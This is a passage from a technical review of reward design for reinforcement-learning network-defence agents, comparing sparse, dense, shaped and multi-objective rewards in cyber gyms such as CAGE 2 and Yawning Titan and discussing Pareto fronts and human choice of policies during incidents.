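Bates and colleagues (2026) call it an open question whether anyone can build a suitable potential for network defence, where the agent sees only part of the network. The mathematics seems to be the smaller obstacle. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) cites work extending the approach to partially observable problems. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a proof for potentials that depend on the whole history of visited states. In a simulator, the designer can even calculate the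 potential from the true state, because the potential terms cancel whether or not the agent can see that state.

Such hints are hard to learn from in practice. In the three-state example, the agent loses 4.6 points when an intruder reaches the staff computer without raising an alert, at a step that looks like any other quiet step. On a real network nobody knows the true state, so the potential would have to depend on alerts, and every false alarm would change it. The extra rewards would still cancel over time, but many of them would encourage the wrong behaviour.

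### Changing the penalties in CAGE 2

Three studies from the Alan Turing Institute test reward design in cyber gyms directly. None of them uses potentials. For the first, published in 2023, Bates and colleagues took the winning agent from CAGE 2 and retrained it with altered rewards, 15 times for each version. They let the agent learn from the altered reward but kept recording the original one, so all versions have comparable scores. These are the averages over 1,000 test episodes of 100 steps:

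| Reward used in training | Direct attacker | Exploring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Original penalties of 0.1, 1 and 10 | −16.0 | −17.0 |
| All penalties divided by ten | −15.9 | −43.7 |
| All penalties multiplied by ten | −16.1 | −17.2 |
| Only the two larger penalties multiplied by ten | −15.7 | −42.2 |
| 0.1 added at steps that would have scored zero | −15.5 | −17.0 |
| 1 added at steps that would have scored zero | −15.8 | −17.2 |
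| Curiosity bonus added | −18.1 | −19.0 |

None of the changes improved the final score by a statistically significant amount, though larger penalties sped up early training against the direct attacker. The curiosity bonus rewards the agent for reaching situations that its model of the network predicts badly. This bonus helped in earlier versions of the CAGE challenges, but Bates and colleagues suspect that bug fixes have since removed the odd strategies it used to uncover.

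Dividing every penalty by ten, as in the second row, doesn't change the best policy, but the agents lost two and a half times as much to the exploring attacker. The fault lies in how the algorithm handles small numbers, though a designer who sees a score of −43.7 might conclude that the weights express the wrong priorities.

Simulator bugs are another reason for caution. *CybORG++* (2024) reported that in the original CAGE 2 software, only certain kinds of break-in reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised machine. Agents trained on that software may have learned from a reward that differed from the published one.

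Bates and colleagues described the CAGE 2 reward as sparse in 2023 and as dense in 2026. Both descriptions are defensible because the reward has many terms but a good defender triggers few of the large ones.

### Five rewards and one common score

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *Less is more?*, compared two sparse rewards with a dense one in Yawning Titan. Their 2026 paper extends the comparison to five rewards and adds MiniCAGE:

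| Reward | In Yawning Titan, at each step | In MiniCAGE, at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse bonus | +1 if no machine is compromised | +1 if no machine is compromised and the attacker is still in the staff subnet |
| Sparse penalty | −1 if every machine is compromised | −1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server |
| Sparse bonus and penalty | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Simple dense | −1 per compromised machine | Not tested |
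| Complex dense | −1 per compromised machine, plus penalties for actions | The standard CAGE 2 reward |

In MiniCAGE, "no machine" presumably leaves out the staff computer where the attack begins, because the defender can never fully clear it.

The totals from these rewards are not comparable. In one set of tests, agents trained on the sparse bonus averaged 100 points per episode and agents trained on the simple dense reward averaged −493, but the difference mostly reflects the units. Bates and colleagues therefore count compromised machines directly. Their ground-truth score for step $t$ is the larger of two counts, one taken during the step and one at its end:

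$$\text{Score}_{GT}(t) = \max\left(m_t^{\text{intra}},\, m_t^{\text{end}}\right)$$

Lower is better. Because of the first count, an intrusion that the defender clears before the end of the step still raises the score.

They also measure how bad the worst episodes are, using conditional value at risk. Each trained agent plays 1,000 test episodes, and the measure is the average score in the worst 5% of them. Since high scores are bad here,

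$$\text{CVaR}_{5\%} = \mathbb{E}\left[X \mid X \ge q_{95}\right]$$

where $X$ is an episode's average score and $q_{95}$ is the level that 95% of episodes stay below. An agent can have a good average and still lose most of the network in one episode out of twenty, and only the second measure would reveal this.

Bates and colleagues trained 25 agents from different random starts for every combination of reward and setting. Most agents used PPO, the most common algorithm for training defending agents. The Yawning Titan networks are lines of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 machines. The attacker enters at a fixed machine and attacks at 90% of steps, and its attacks never fail. The defender can scan the network, restore a machine or, in the extended version, place a decoy.

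### Results in Yawning Titan

With decoys available, and averaged over all network sizes and orders of play, the results were:

| Reward | Compromised machines | 95% confidence interval | Worst 5% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse bonus and penalty | 2.00 | 1.38 to 2.63 | 2.16 |
| Sparse bonus | 2.69 | 2.02 to 3.36 | 2.87 |
| Complex dense | 6.21 | 5.10 to 7.32 | 6.52 |
| Simple dense | 6.29 | 5.14 to 7.44 | 6.60 |
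| Sparse penalty | 10.29 | 9.10 to 11.47 | 10.90 |

The two rewards that include the bonus clearly perform best. Each average covers fifteen settings, however, and one setting has an outsized effect. In the 50-machine network with a random order of play, where the attacker sometimes moves twice in a row, agents trained with the sparse bonus and penalty lost an average of 18 machines. This setting alone contributes 1.20 to their overall average of 2.00. In the other fourteen settings they lost about 0.9 machines on average, compared with about 4.4 for the simple dense reward. The sparse rewards are therefore better than the table suggests in most settings, but poor in the one that Bates and colleagues consider most realistic. The best of the 25 agents in that setting lost an average of only 0.94 machines, so the results depended heavily on the luck of the training run.

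When the attacker moves first, no defender can score below 0.90, because an attack succeeds at 90% of steps before the defender can respond. In the 50-machine network, all 25 agents trained on the sparse bonus reached that limit, but none of the agents trained on either dense reward did.

The sparse bonus does worse when the defender moves first and has no decoys. The attacker then has the last move, so even a perfect defender has a clean network at the end of only one step in ten, which makes the bonus rare. The 2025 study found that the dense reward did better in networks of 10 or more machines. In the largest network, 8.30 machines were compromised with the dense reward and 12.68 with the sparse bonus. Adding the penalty for total loss seems to help. The 2026 paper's averages over the five network sizes are 1.11 for the combined reward, 3.10 for the simple dense reward and 5.11 for the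 bonus alone.

The paper reports 14.31 for the combined reward in the 50-machine network, which is too high for an average of 1.11 over five network sizes and may be a misprint for 1.43. Another table shows the complex dense reward losing 8.73 machines in a network of only five. These errors don't affect the overall ranking, but they make individual entries less trustworthy. The two studies are also not independent, since many of the 2025 scores reappear in the 2026 study with the sign reversed.

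Bates and colleagues repeated the Yawning Titan tests with DQN, an older algorithm that estimates the value of each action. The two sparse rewards again did better on average, with 1.12 compromised machines for the sparse bonus and penalty and 1.48 for the sparse bonus, against 3.80 for the simple dense reward. However, their table shows that the simple dense reward did best when the defender moved first, at 0.77 compromised machines against 1.25 and 2.12 for the sparse rewards. This contradicts their statement that one of the two sparse rewards was also best in every configuration with DQN.

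### Why the sparse penalty fails

The sparse penalty treats all networks short of total loss alike, so an agent that saves one machine out of fifty gets the same score as one that saves all fifty. When the attacker moved first in Yawning Titan, agents trained with this penalty averaged a reward of 0.0, the highest possible, even though an average of 9.3 machines were compromised.

The penalty also becomes rarer as the agent improves. Once the agent can usually prevent total loss, nearly every episode returns zero, and the agent has almost nothing left to learn from. The bonus becomes more common as the agent improves, because the network is clean more often.

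In MiniCAGE, agents trained only to avoid disruptions of the operational server suffered 4.93 per episode, more than any other group. Agents trained on the sparse bonus, which has no term for disruptions, suffered 0.28. They protected the server better by preventing the early stages of the attack.

### Whether the sign or the sparseness matters

Whether a reward is positive or negative explains little about how well it works, although all the rewards that did badly consist only of penalties. Bates and colleagues tested this on ten machines by subtracting 1 from the sparse bonus, which gives 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise. When the attacker went first, all 25 agents still reached the limit of 0.90. With a random order and decoys, the shifted version scored 1.22 and the original 0.99, while the dense rewards scored above 6. The researchers also made the simple dense reward positive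 by giving 1 point per clean machine, but it did about as badly as before.

It is less clear that sparseness explains the rest, because both versions can give nonzero rewards often. The shifted reward gives −1 at every step when any machine is compromised, which is most steps early in training. A well-trained agent can collect the original bonus at all 100 steps of an episode. Both versions treat one compromised machine the same as ten, so the agent gains nothing by settling for a mostly clean network. "All-or-nothing" may therefore describe the successful rewards better than "sparse".

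The size of the rewards is an alternative explanation. In a 50-machine network, the simple dense reward can reach −50 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value of a completely lost network is −5,000, while under the sparse bonus it is 0. PPO limits the size of each update, and in the standard implementation one limit covers both the value estimate and the policy. When Bates and colleagues shifted the sparse bonus by various constants, corrections to the value estimate used up so much of this limit that the policy barely learned. The constants had little effect only after they separated the value estimate from the policy and retuned the algorithm.

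Those shifts changed the value of the worst state by less than 20 points. The dense rewards involve far larger values, and the main experiments used default settings. Some of the dense rewards' poor performance may therefore come from their scale, as with the CAGE 2 penalties that Bates and colleagues divided by ten in 2023. Dividing the simple dense reward by the number of machines would test this, because the reward would stay dense but be on the same scale as the bonus. None of the five rewards is scaled this way.

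### Results in MiniCAGE

MiniCAGE is the more realistic test, with three subnets, machines of different kinds and a wider choice of actions. The attacker is the direct one. The first two rows below are averages per step, and the others are counts per 100-step episode:

| Measure | Sparse bonus | Sparse bonus and penalty | Sparse penalty | Standard CAGE 2 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised machines | 1.29 | 1.35 | 2.77 | 1.41 |
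| Same, worst 5% of episodes | 3.11 | 2.93 | 3.64 | 2.02 |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.28 | 2.56 | 4.93 | 0.03 |
| Attacker in full control of the operational server | 0.33 | 3.94 | 11.55 | 8.12 |
| Attacker in full control of an enterprise machine | 1.31 | 2.72 | 2.25 | 21.80 |
| Attacker in full control of a staff computer | 20.64 | 22.16 | 1.07 | 4.20 |
| Restores by the defender | 66.3 | 75.2 | 28.6 | 85.6 |

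The sparse bonus has the lowest average, but it beats the standard reward by only 0.12 machines, or about 9%, and the confidence intervals overlap slightly. In Yawning Titan, agents trained with dense rewards lost more than twice as many machines as those trained with sparse rewards. Bates and colleagues claim in their plain-language summary that the advantage of sparse rewards grows with the size and realism of the environment. The Yawning Titan results support the claim about size, but the comparison between the two gyms is evidence against the claim about realism.

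The paper's claim that sparse rewards lead to lower-risk policies does not hold in MiniCAGE either. In the worst 5% of episodes, agents trained on the sparse bonus lost 3.11 machines, compared with 2.02 for the standard reward. With DQN, the figures were 2.97 and 2.32. The sparse bonus also led to about nine times as many disruptions of the operational server, roughly one every four episodes instead of one every thirty-three.

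The table suggests how this happens. Agents with the sparse bonus almost always stop the attacker among the staff computers, but when an attacker reaches the operational server, it usually causes a disruption. Agents with the standard reward let the attacker reach that server about eight times per episode and nearly always prevent the disruption. Perhaps the agents with the sparse bonus encounter an attacker on the server too rarely in training to learn what to do. The bonus also gives them no particular reason to hurry, since the step scores zero whether the intruder is on the operational server or on a second staff computer.

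Bates and colleagues suggest that further tuning might remove the extra disruptions. They argue that the sparse agents are better aligned with security goals because they confine the attacker to the least important machines. The sparse bonus looks better for preventing theft, since customer records would be on the enterprise servers, but a factory that stops when its operational server stops would probably choose the standard reward. Scored on the standard CAGE 2 reward, agents with the sparse bonus lose more on average than agents without it (1.37 points per step against 0.99) but less in the median (0.97 against 1.09). This fits a policy that usually does well and occasionally fails badly.

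### How sparing the sparse agents are

Bates and colleagues also report that sparse rewards can make agents use disruptive actions sparingly, even when the reward doesn't penalize those actions. In MiniCAGE, the sparse bonus reduced restores from 86 to 66 per episode. It also shifted them to less important machines, with 63 on staff computers and 3 on enterprise machines. But 66 restores in 100 steps is still a lot. If the 63 on staff computers were spread evenly, each of the five would be rebuilt about once every eight steps.

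In Yawning Titan, restraint depended on the order of play. These are the average numbers of restores in 100 steps when decoys were available:

| Order of play | Sparse bonus | Sparse bonus and penalty | Simple dense | Complex dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker first | 100 | 100 | 88 | 81 |
| Defender first | 1 | 33 | 60 | 41 |
| Random | 59 | 74 | 89 | 81 |

When the attacker moved first, agents trained on either reward with the bonus restored a machine at every step, including the one step in ten when no attack had occurred. When the defender moved first, agents trained on the sparse bonus placed decoys at 99 steps out of 100 and rarely restored anything. The reward was the same in both cases and gave no weight to interruption. The agents found that restores worked in the first setting and decoys in the second. An agent that rarely interrupts users for this reason may start interrupting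 them when the attacker's timing changes.

The ground-truth score does not measure uptime or data loss, so the agent that restores a machine at all 100 steps gets 0.90, the best score possible in that setting. If that machine were the file server, its forty users would never be able to open a document. The score also gives a staff computer the same weight as the operational server.

This favors rewards that don't penalize actions. Agents trained on the standard CAGE 2 reward lose a point for every restore during training, but not during the test. That could easily produce a gap of 0.12 machines in MiniCAGE. It cannot be the main explanation in Yawning Titan, because the simple dense reward doesn't penalize actions either and still did badly.

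### What a real network would change

The sparse bonus works in these gyms partly because each episode starts with a clean or nearly clean network, as Bates and colleagues point out. The agent receives the bonus from the beginning and only has to learn how to keep it. An agent that starts on a network with ten compromised machines would receive nothing for cleaning the first nine. In a company with thousands of computers, at least one is likely to be infected on most days, so the agent might almost never receive the bonus.

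Potential-based shaping could help with this. If the potential falls by a fixed amount for each compromised machine, the agent gets a graded signal as it cleans up, and the all-or-nothing reward still determines the best policy. The simulator already counts compromised machines for the ground-truth score. This combination seems well worth testing in a gym. Neither the reward nor the potential would be available on a live network, where nobody has a reliable count of compromised machines, so the agent would have to finish training before deployment.

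Adding uptime to the reward is harder. A designer could give the bonus only when no machine is compromised and no user has failed to reach a service. That reward has no visible weights, but the agent loses the same bonus whether one person is locked out of a file for a minute or an intruder is on every machine. An agent that had already interrupted one user would lose nothing more in that step by interrupting the other thirty-nine. To make the smaller failure count for less, the designer would have to grade the failures, which means choosing weights again.

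## Keeping the objectives apart: vector rewards and Pareto fronts

Designers can postpone the choice of weights by giving the agent several rewards at each step instead of one. A vector reward is a list of numbers with one entry for each objective. If an intruder holds two machines and three users fail to open a file, the agent might receive (−2, −3), where a single reward would be −5. Adding up each entry over time gives a policy $\pi$ a separate expected return for each of its $k$ objectives:

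$$\mathbf{J}(\pi) = \big(J_1(\pi),\, J_2(\pi),\, \dots,\, J_k(\pi)\big)$$

If one policy allows less theft but causes more downtime than another, someone must decide how much each matters before the two can be ranked. No such decision is needed when one policy dominates the other. Under the usual definition, which *MOCHA* (2026) sets out, a policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates.

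### Four policies for the file server

Suppose a company compares four policies for its file server by their average results over a year. The figures are invented.

| Policy | Files stolen | Hours of outage |
|---|---|---|
| A: isolate the server at every alert | 10 | 90 |
| B: isolate it only after several alerts | 60 | 60 |
| C: never isolate it | 90 | 10 |
| D: isolate it at random times | 70 | 70 |

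B dominates D, so nobody should choose D. The other three are on the Pareto front. B is a poor compromise because the intruder has copied many files by the time several alerts have arrived, and the server still goes offline. However, a company that could tolerate neither 90 stolen files nor 90 hours of outage might prefer B.

A weighted sum never selects B. Let $w$ be the weight of a stolen file and $1-w$ the weight of an hour of outage. The total is $90-80w$ for A, $60$ for B and $10+80w$ for C. For any $w$, either A or C has a total of 50 or less. On a graph, B lies above the straight line that joins A and C, and a weighted sum cannot select policies on such a non-convex stretch of the front.

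Chebyshev weighting can. It measures how far a policy falls short of the best value on each objective, here 10 files and 10 hours, multiplies each shortfall by its weight and counts only the largest result:

$$\max\big\{\,w\,(\text{files}-10),\;\; (1-w)\,(\text{hours}-10)\,\big\}$$

Lower is better in every column:

| Policy | Weighted sum, $w=0.2$ | Weighted sum, $w=0.5$ | Weighted sum, $w=0.8$ | Chebyshev, $w=0.5$ |
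|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74 | 50 | 26 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 25 |
| C | 26 | 50 | 74 | 40 |
| D | 70 | 70 | 70 | 30 |

B wins under Chebyshev weighting for any $w$ between about 0.38 and 0.62.

This advantage is limited because the company could also toss a coin each January and follow A or C for the year. It would then average 50 stolen files and 50 hours of outage a year, both lower than under B. B is preferable only if the company cares about the result in each year rather than the long-run average, or does not want to justify a random choice to its staff. Chebyshev weighting is also awkward to train with, since the largest shortfall over a year is not the sum of the largest shortfalls on each day.

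### Training one policy or many

Single-policy methods need the trade-off before training and produce one policy to match. Multi-policy methods look for many policies along the Pareto front, and someone chooses among them afterwards. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for producing many policies because the preferred trade-off is usually hard to predict and can change. Its example is a robot that should move fast when it has plenty of energy and carefully when it does not. The priorities for a payroll server similarly change every month.

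The simplest way to get many policies is to run a single-policy method repeatedly with different weights. More elaborate methods learn about several trade-offs at once. *From Intents to Actions* (2026), a paper on self-managing networks, describes one example, multi-objective Q-learning, in which each action can bring a list of rewards instead of one number.

### Network defence against users' access

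O'Driscoll and colleagues tried both approaches on a modified CAGE 2 network. In the original network the defending agent mastered one of the objectives every time, which left little to trade off. That is why they doubled the number of enterprise servers. They also added four staff computers and ran episodes of 512 steps against the exploring attacker. The agent had two objectives:

- Network defence, which is the sum of the usual CAGE 2 penalties.
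- User access, which earns 1 point for each port that a user agent can reach on a randomly chosen machine. A port is a numbered entry point at which a program accepts connections.

User access is an imperfect measure of uptime because the agent can raise it by starting services that nobody asked for, which opens more ports. On a real network, each of those services could give an attacker another way in. Restoring a machine closes the extra ports and so lowers user access. Network defence already penalises restores, so the two objectives overlap.

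For the single-policy method, O'Driscoll and colleagues used a multi-objective version of PPO. Ordinary PPO estimates how much better an action turned out than expected. The multi-objective version makes a separate estimate for each objective, then combines them using the designer's weights. They trained policies with eleven weightings, from defence only to access only in steps of 0.1, and tested each policy over 1,000 episodes.

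Their appendix lists eleven pairs of average scores. Other policies dominate two of these, at (−781, 3,218) and (−733, 2,488). The remaining nine give the following rates of exchange:

| Network defence | User access | Access gained per defence point lost since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| −687 | 2,360 | |
| −716 | 2,699 | 11.6 |
| −741 | 3,535 | 34.1 |
| −873 | 3,662 | 1.0 |
| −1,159 | 4,817 | 4.0 |
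| −1,754 | 5,181 | 0.6 |
| −2,153 | 5,262 | 0.2 |
| −2,731 | 5,449 | 0.3 |
| −4,577 | 5,498 | 0.03 |

As the defence score falls from −687 to −1,159, access doubles from 4.6 reachable ports per step to 9.4, and each defence point lost adds 5.2 points of access. As the score falls further to −4,577, access rises by only 14%, and each defence point lost adds 0.2 points. At −4,577, the attacker reaches the operational server and disrupts it.

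A manager could use these figures without knowing the exact value of either objective. The policy at (−1,159, 4,817) is the best of the eleven for anyone who values a defence point at between 0.6 and 3 points of access, so people who disagree a good deal about that value could still accept the same policy.

The individual points are less reliable. If every training run had found the best policy for its weights, the rates in the last column would fall steadily, because a weighted sum cannot select a policy behind the line between two others. Instead, the rates fluctuate, and five of the eleven policies, including the two dominated ones, would not be the best choice under any weights. The policies also seem to be listed in order of weight. If so, the policy trained with equal weights scored −873 and 3,662, a total of 2,789, while the one trained with weights of 0.4 for defence and 0.6 for access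 totals 3,658, making it better even under equal weights. This may be due to luck in training, or to the agents apparently learning from discounted returns but being scored on undiscounted ones. Either way, a designer should compare all the trained policies under the preferred weights instead of assuming that the policy trained with those weights is best.

O'Driscoll and colleagues repeated the exercise with Chebyshev weighting. More policies clustered at the extremes, and a few scored slightly higher than before. This modest result is about what one would expect if the true front has no large non-convex stretch. They cite Yang and Liu's earlier study of attacking agents, in which linear weights missed some good policies.

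The time needed to train a policy for every weighting grows quickly as objectives are added. At about four hours per policy, two objectives weighted in steps of 0.1 give 11 weightings and take 44 hours. Three objectives give 66 weightings and take 11 days, and four give 286 weightings and take 48 days.

Once the policies exist, switching between them is easy. O'Driscoll and colleagues switched from the defence-only policy to the access-only policy at step 256, halfway through an episode, and in another run switched the other way. The agent's actions and scores changed markedly each time. These were example runs, so they do not show how much lasting damage an intruder does before a switch back to defence.

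### Why the Pareto-conditioned network failed

O'Driscoll and colleagues also tried a multi-policy method, the Pareto-conditioned network. This single neural network receives the usual observation, a target return for each objective and a number of remaining steps. It learns from its own best episodes which actions went with which returns. After training, an operator should be able to request, for example, returns of −1,159 on defence and 4,817 on access, and get a policy that roughly achieves them.

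Training took 48 hours, about as long as for the eleven separate policies. The researchers then gave the network each of the eleven pairs of scores as a target and ran 1,000 episodes per target. The choice of target made little difference to the results, which varied widely between episodes. Access was often higher than with multi-objective PPO, but defence was generally worse.

The likely reason is noise. If the attacker happens to wander around the staff computers for a whole episode and never finds a server, the defending agent gets an excellent defence score, and the network learns to repeat its actions even if they did nothing useful. O'Driscoll and colleagues point out that the method cannot distinguish luck from good actions. Their game has two sources of luck, the attacker's wandering and the random choice of machines in the access score, and real computer networks have many more.

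The settings may have contributed. Researchers often judge a front by its hypervolume, the area between the front and a reference point that is normally worse than every policy. The reference point in the appendix is (−500, 6,500), which is better on both objectives than any of the eleven policies. Under the usual definition, the hypervolume would then be zero and could not have measured progress. The reference point might be a misprint, but it is a reason not to reject the method based on one experiment.

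### The claim of faster and better learning

O'Driscoll and colleagues report that multi-objective PPO learned about 30% faster than ordinary PPO and ended with returns about 17% higher. Ordinary PPO maximised the sum of all the CAGE 2 penalties. The multi-objective version had two equally weighted objectives, one for the attacker's access and the other for disruptions and restores.

The paper does not specify whether the equal weights were 1 and 1 or 0.5 and 0.5. This matters because the returns are negative, so halving them makes an agent look better. If ordinary PPO scores −1,000, a return 17% higher is −830. With weights of 1, the multi-objective agent lost less than PPO. With weights of 0.5, its unweighted return would be −1,660, which is 66% worse than PPO's, and an agent identical to PPO would have scored −500 and appeared 50% better. The weights in the eleven-policy experiment add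 up to 1, so 0.5 is a real possibility.

The gain could also be real. O'Driscoll and colleagues suggest that one objective may be much easier to learn than the other, and that separating them lets the agent learn the easier one first. Neither percentage is good evidence for vector rewards until someone recalculates the scores on the same scale.

### Whether one number is enough

Some prominent researchers see no need for vector rewards. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. They define reward as a single number and hold that it can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk.

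Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that weighted sums miss policies on non-convex parts of the Pareto front, and that no single number can represent a strict order of priority. They also argued that an agent with a vector reward can learn about goals it is not currently pursuing, so it can adapt almost at once if its priorities change. An agent that has only ever received a combined score has no such knowledge to use.

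Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, made part of this dispute precise. They consider rewards that depend only on the current state and action, and ask when one such reward can rank all policies in the same order as a rule that combines several objectives. They prove that if any single reward can do this, then so can a weighted sum:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, R_i(s,a)$$

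Therefore, if no weighted sum can reproduce a rule, no other single reward of this kind can either. Apart from trivial cases, such rewards cannot express strict priorities, limits on one objective, or judging a policy by its worst objective. In the file-server example, a company might want as few stolen files as possible with at most 60 hours of outage a year. That rule selects B, which no weighted sum does.

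Of Skalse and Abate's results, this one is the most directly relevant to network defence, because organisations often state their wishes as limits and priorities. It depends on several assumptions. One is that the single reward must rank all policies correctly, not just put the best one first. If the designer already knows which policy is best, some single reward will make it optimal, provided that the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Skalse and Abate defend the stricter requirement on the grounds that training rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of imperfect ones matters. The uneven results of O'Driscoll and colleagues support this argument.

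The proof also applies only when the single reward uses the same states as the original problem, so a designer can get around it by adding a counter to the state. If the agent can see how many hours of outage there have been this year, the reward can include a heavy penalty from the 61st hour. This works for a yearly limit but not for a limit on the average over many years, because the counter covers only the current year.

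Molina-Markham, Robaina and colleagues (2025), in *Training RL Agents for Multi-Objective Network Defense Tasks*, show how far a single number can go. They are at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and the US National Security Agency, and by "multi-objective" they mean training one agent on many tasks with different goals. They do not compute a Pareto front. Each task has a goal that is either met or missed, and a measure $x$ that should be close to zero. At the end of an episode the agent can receive

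$$r = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-x^2} + \tfrac{1}{2} & \text{if the goal is met} \\[2pt] \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-x^2} & \text{if it is missed} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the goal is that no data leaves the network, and $x$ measures users' failed file transfers. An episode without theft always scores more than 0.5, however bad the service, while one with theft scores 0.5 or less, so preventing theft takes priority over service within a single episode.

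The agent maximises its average score over many episodes, so it can accept some theft in exchange for better service. A policy that always prevents theft but ruins the service scores about 0.5. A policy with perfect service that lets data out in 40% of episodes scores $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. The agent would choose the second policy, although the formula seems to put preventing theft first.

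Skalse and Abate also reject the claim about attitudes to risk. They prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, if two rewards rank all possible histories in the same order, their totals differ only by rescaling and shifting. A company that would survive one very bad day but not five in a row can't express this by applying a nonlinear function to each day's reward, though a counter would again help.

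An instruction such as "always remain able to restore the database" concerns what the agent could do rather than what it does, so it depends on which states the agent could still reach. In a known simulator, the designer can work out which states still allow a restore and penalise the others, but that reward may be wrong on a different network.

Vamplew and colleagues have the stronger case on the theoretical question. In practice, their point about changing priorities seems more important for network defence than their point about non-convex fronts. In O'Driscoll and colleagues' experiment, a weighted sum was enough to find the most useful policy, but they had to train eleven policies to find out which weights produced it.

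### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Most recent work still combines the objectives into one number. *CSLE* (2026), which presents a platform for training security agents, multiplies service to clients by a weight and subtracts the cost of intrusions.

Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, offer an alternative to training a policy for every weighting. They work at Kitware, an American software company, and add three critical servers to the CAGE 2 network that the standard reward leaves out. An ordinary PPO agent learns to ignore these servers. The researchers write a second policy that favours actions protecting the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the servers, and mix the two while the agent is running:

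$$\pi(a \mid o) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{RL}}(a \mid o) + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{align}}(a \mid o)$$

Here $o$ is the observation and $a$ is the action. An operator can move $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 at any time without retraining. The researchers also tested an automatic version that sets $\alpha$ to 1 when it detects an attack on a relevant server and to 0 otherwise. They tested agents trained with a bonus for protecting the servers as well.

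The results below come from *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025), for a network of 16 machines and an attacker that targets the three servers. The damage score prioritizes confidentiality, with a weight of 0.6, over integrity and availability, with weights of 0.2 each. The paper also tested weights that put availability first.

| Agent | Standard reward | Damage to the three servers |
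|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | −588 | 0.61 |
| Mixed, $\alpha = 0.5$ | −991 | 0.29 |
| Mixed, $\alpha = 1$ | −3,648 | 0.27 |
| Automatic switching | −970 | 0.28 |
| Trained with a moderate bonus | −658 | 0.28 |

Moving $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 1 lowers the reward by 2,657 points and barely reduces damage. The agent trained with the bonus also dominates both the mixed agent at $\alpha = 0.5$ and the automatic agent. These results suggest that, at least on this network, changing $\alpha$ traces a curve well inside the Pareto front, although Mujtaba and colleagues describe it as tracing the front itself.

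They argue that mixing works better on larger networks, where training with a bonus "collapses". Their evidence is how often the agent takes an action that suits the priority. Mixing does well on this measure almost by construction, since an agent that follows the second policy half the time will take suitable actions about half the time. The damage scores favour mixing less consistently. With 46 machines and confidentiality as the priority, a larger bonus gives a damage score of 0.32 and a reward of −3,136, while mixing at 0.5 gives 0.31 and −3,655. With availability as the priority, the bonus does fail, with a damage score of 0.48 against 0.14 for mixing, but mixing lowers the reward to −11,627, compared with −2,974 for the bonus.

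"Availability" also has a narrow meaning in this study. It covers successful attacks on the servers, and restoring a compromised server counts in its favour even though this takes the server offline for a step. The results are therefore only loosely related to users' uptime.

The Pareto front depends on the attacker. Mixing at 0.5 increases the loss on the standard reward by 69% against the attacker that targets the three servers, but by only 10% against one that ignores them. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a small idealised model, in which the trade-offs between security risk, overhead and lost availability change with the frequency and speed of attacks. A company that chooses a policy from a front measured against one simulated attacker may face quite different trade-offs in a real attack.

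Policies with similar scores can also protect different things. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) compared a reinforcement-learning agent with two anomaly detectors on 74,909 real, analyst-labelled alerts. The systems only selected alerts for analysts to investigate. When each selected 32 groups of similar alerts, all three kept harmless alerts below 10% of the total but chose almost entirely different groups. Someone picking a policy from a Pareto front should therefore look at what each candidate does as well as its scores.

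### Who picks the policy during an incident

A Pareto front leaves the final choice to a person, who has little time to study it during an incident. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) estimates the effect of waiting for a person, using a response simulator and 73 attack cases. When simulated staff reviewed every alert, they contained 32 attacks, with a median time of 28.7 minutes. A language model that isolated machines whenever it was at least 80% confident contained only 17, but with a median time of 8.9 minutes. Two of the model's 16 actions a day affected innocent users or machines. Waiting for staff review gave an intruder about 20 minutes longer to copy files.

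Some guidance nevertheless leaves the decision to people. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) holds that an administrator should approve any response that may interrupt legitimate services. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) instructs evaluators to set their weights only after they understand the incident. Fast containment should count for more when data are leaking, and side effects should count for more when the affected system is a production database or a medical device. Waiting to set the weights is sensible when judging a response afterwards, but a defending agent may have to act before anyone understands the incident.

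A better approach is to choose the policies in advance and only switch between them during an incident. The head of the business unit could approve two or three policies from the Pareto front, perhaps one for ordinary days, one for payroll week and one for a confirmed theft. The officer on duty would then pick one, and the agent would act within seconds under whichever policy was in force. The choice should be described by its results, such as "twice as many services reachable, and intruders on more machines", because few managers could say what a weight of 0.6 means. The agent could help by explaining its recommendation. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) would require an agent to justify containment by its effects on data, availability and business continuity, and to predict what will happen if nobody acts.

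Mujtaba and colleagues' automatic rule removes even the duty officer's choice. It doesn't react until one step after an attack on a critical server succeeds. An attacker who knew the rule could also keep a critical server compromised to hold the agent at $\alpha = 1$ and draw its attention away from the operational server. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest changing $\alpha$ at early signs of compromise instead. That would shorten the delay but also let false alarms change the agent's priorities.

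## Setting limits instead of weights: constraints and priority orders

Many organisations already set a limit on either downtime or data theft and keep the other as low as they can within that limit, so they don't have to decide how many stolen files are as bad as an hour of outage. A defending agent can learn under the same kind of limit, and its designer then doesn't have to choose a weight beforehand.

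### Limits that organisations already set

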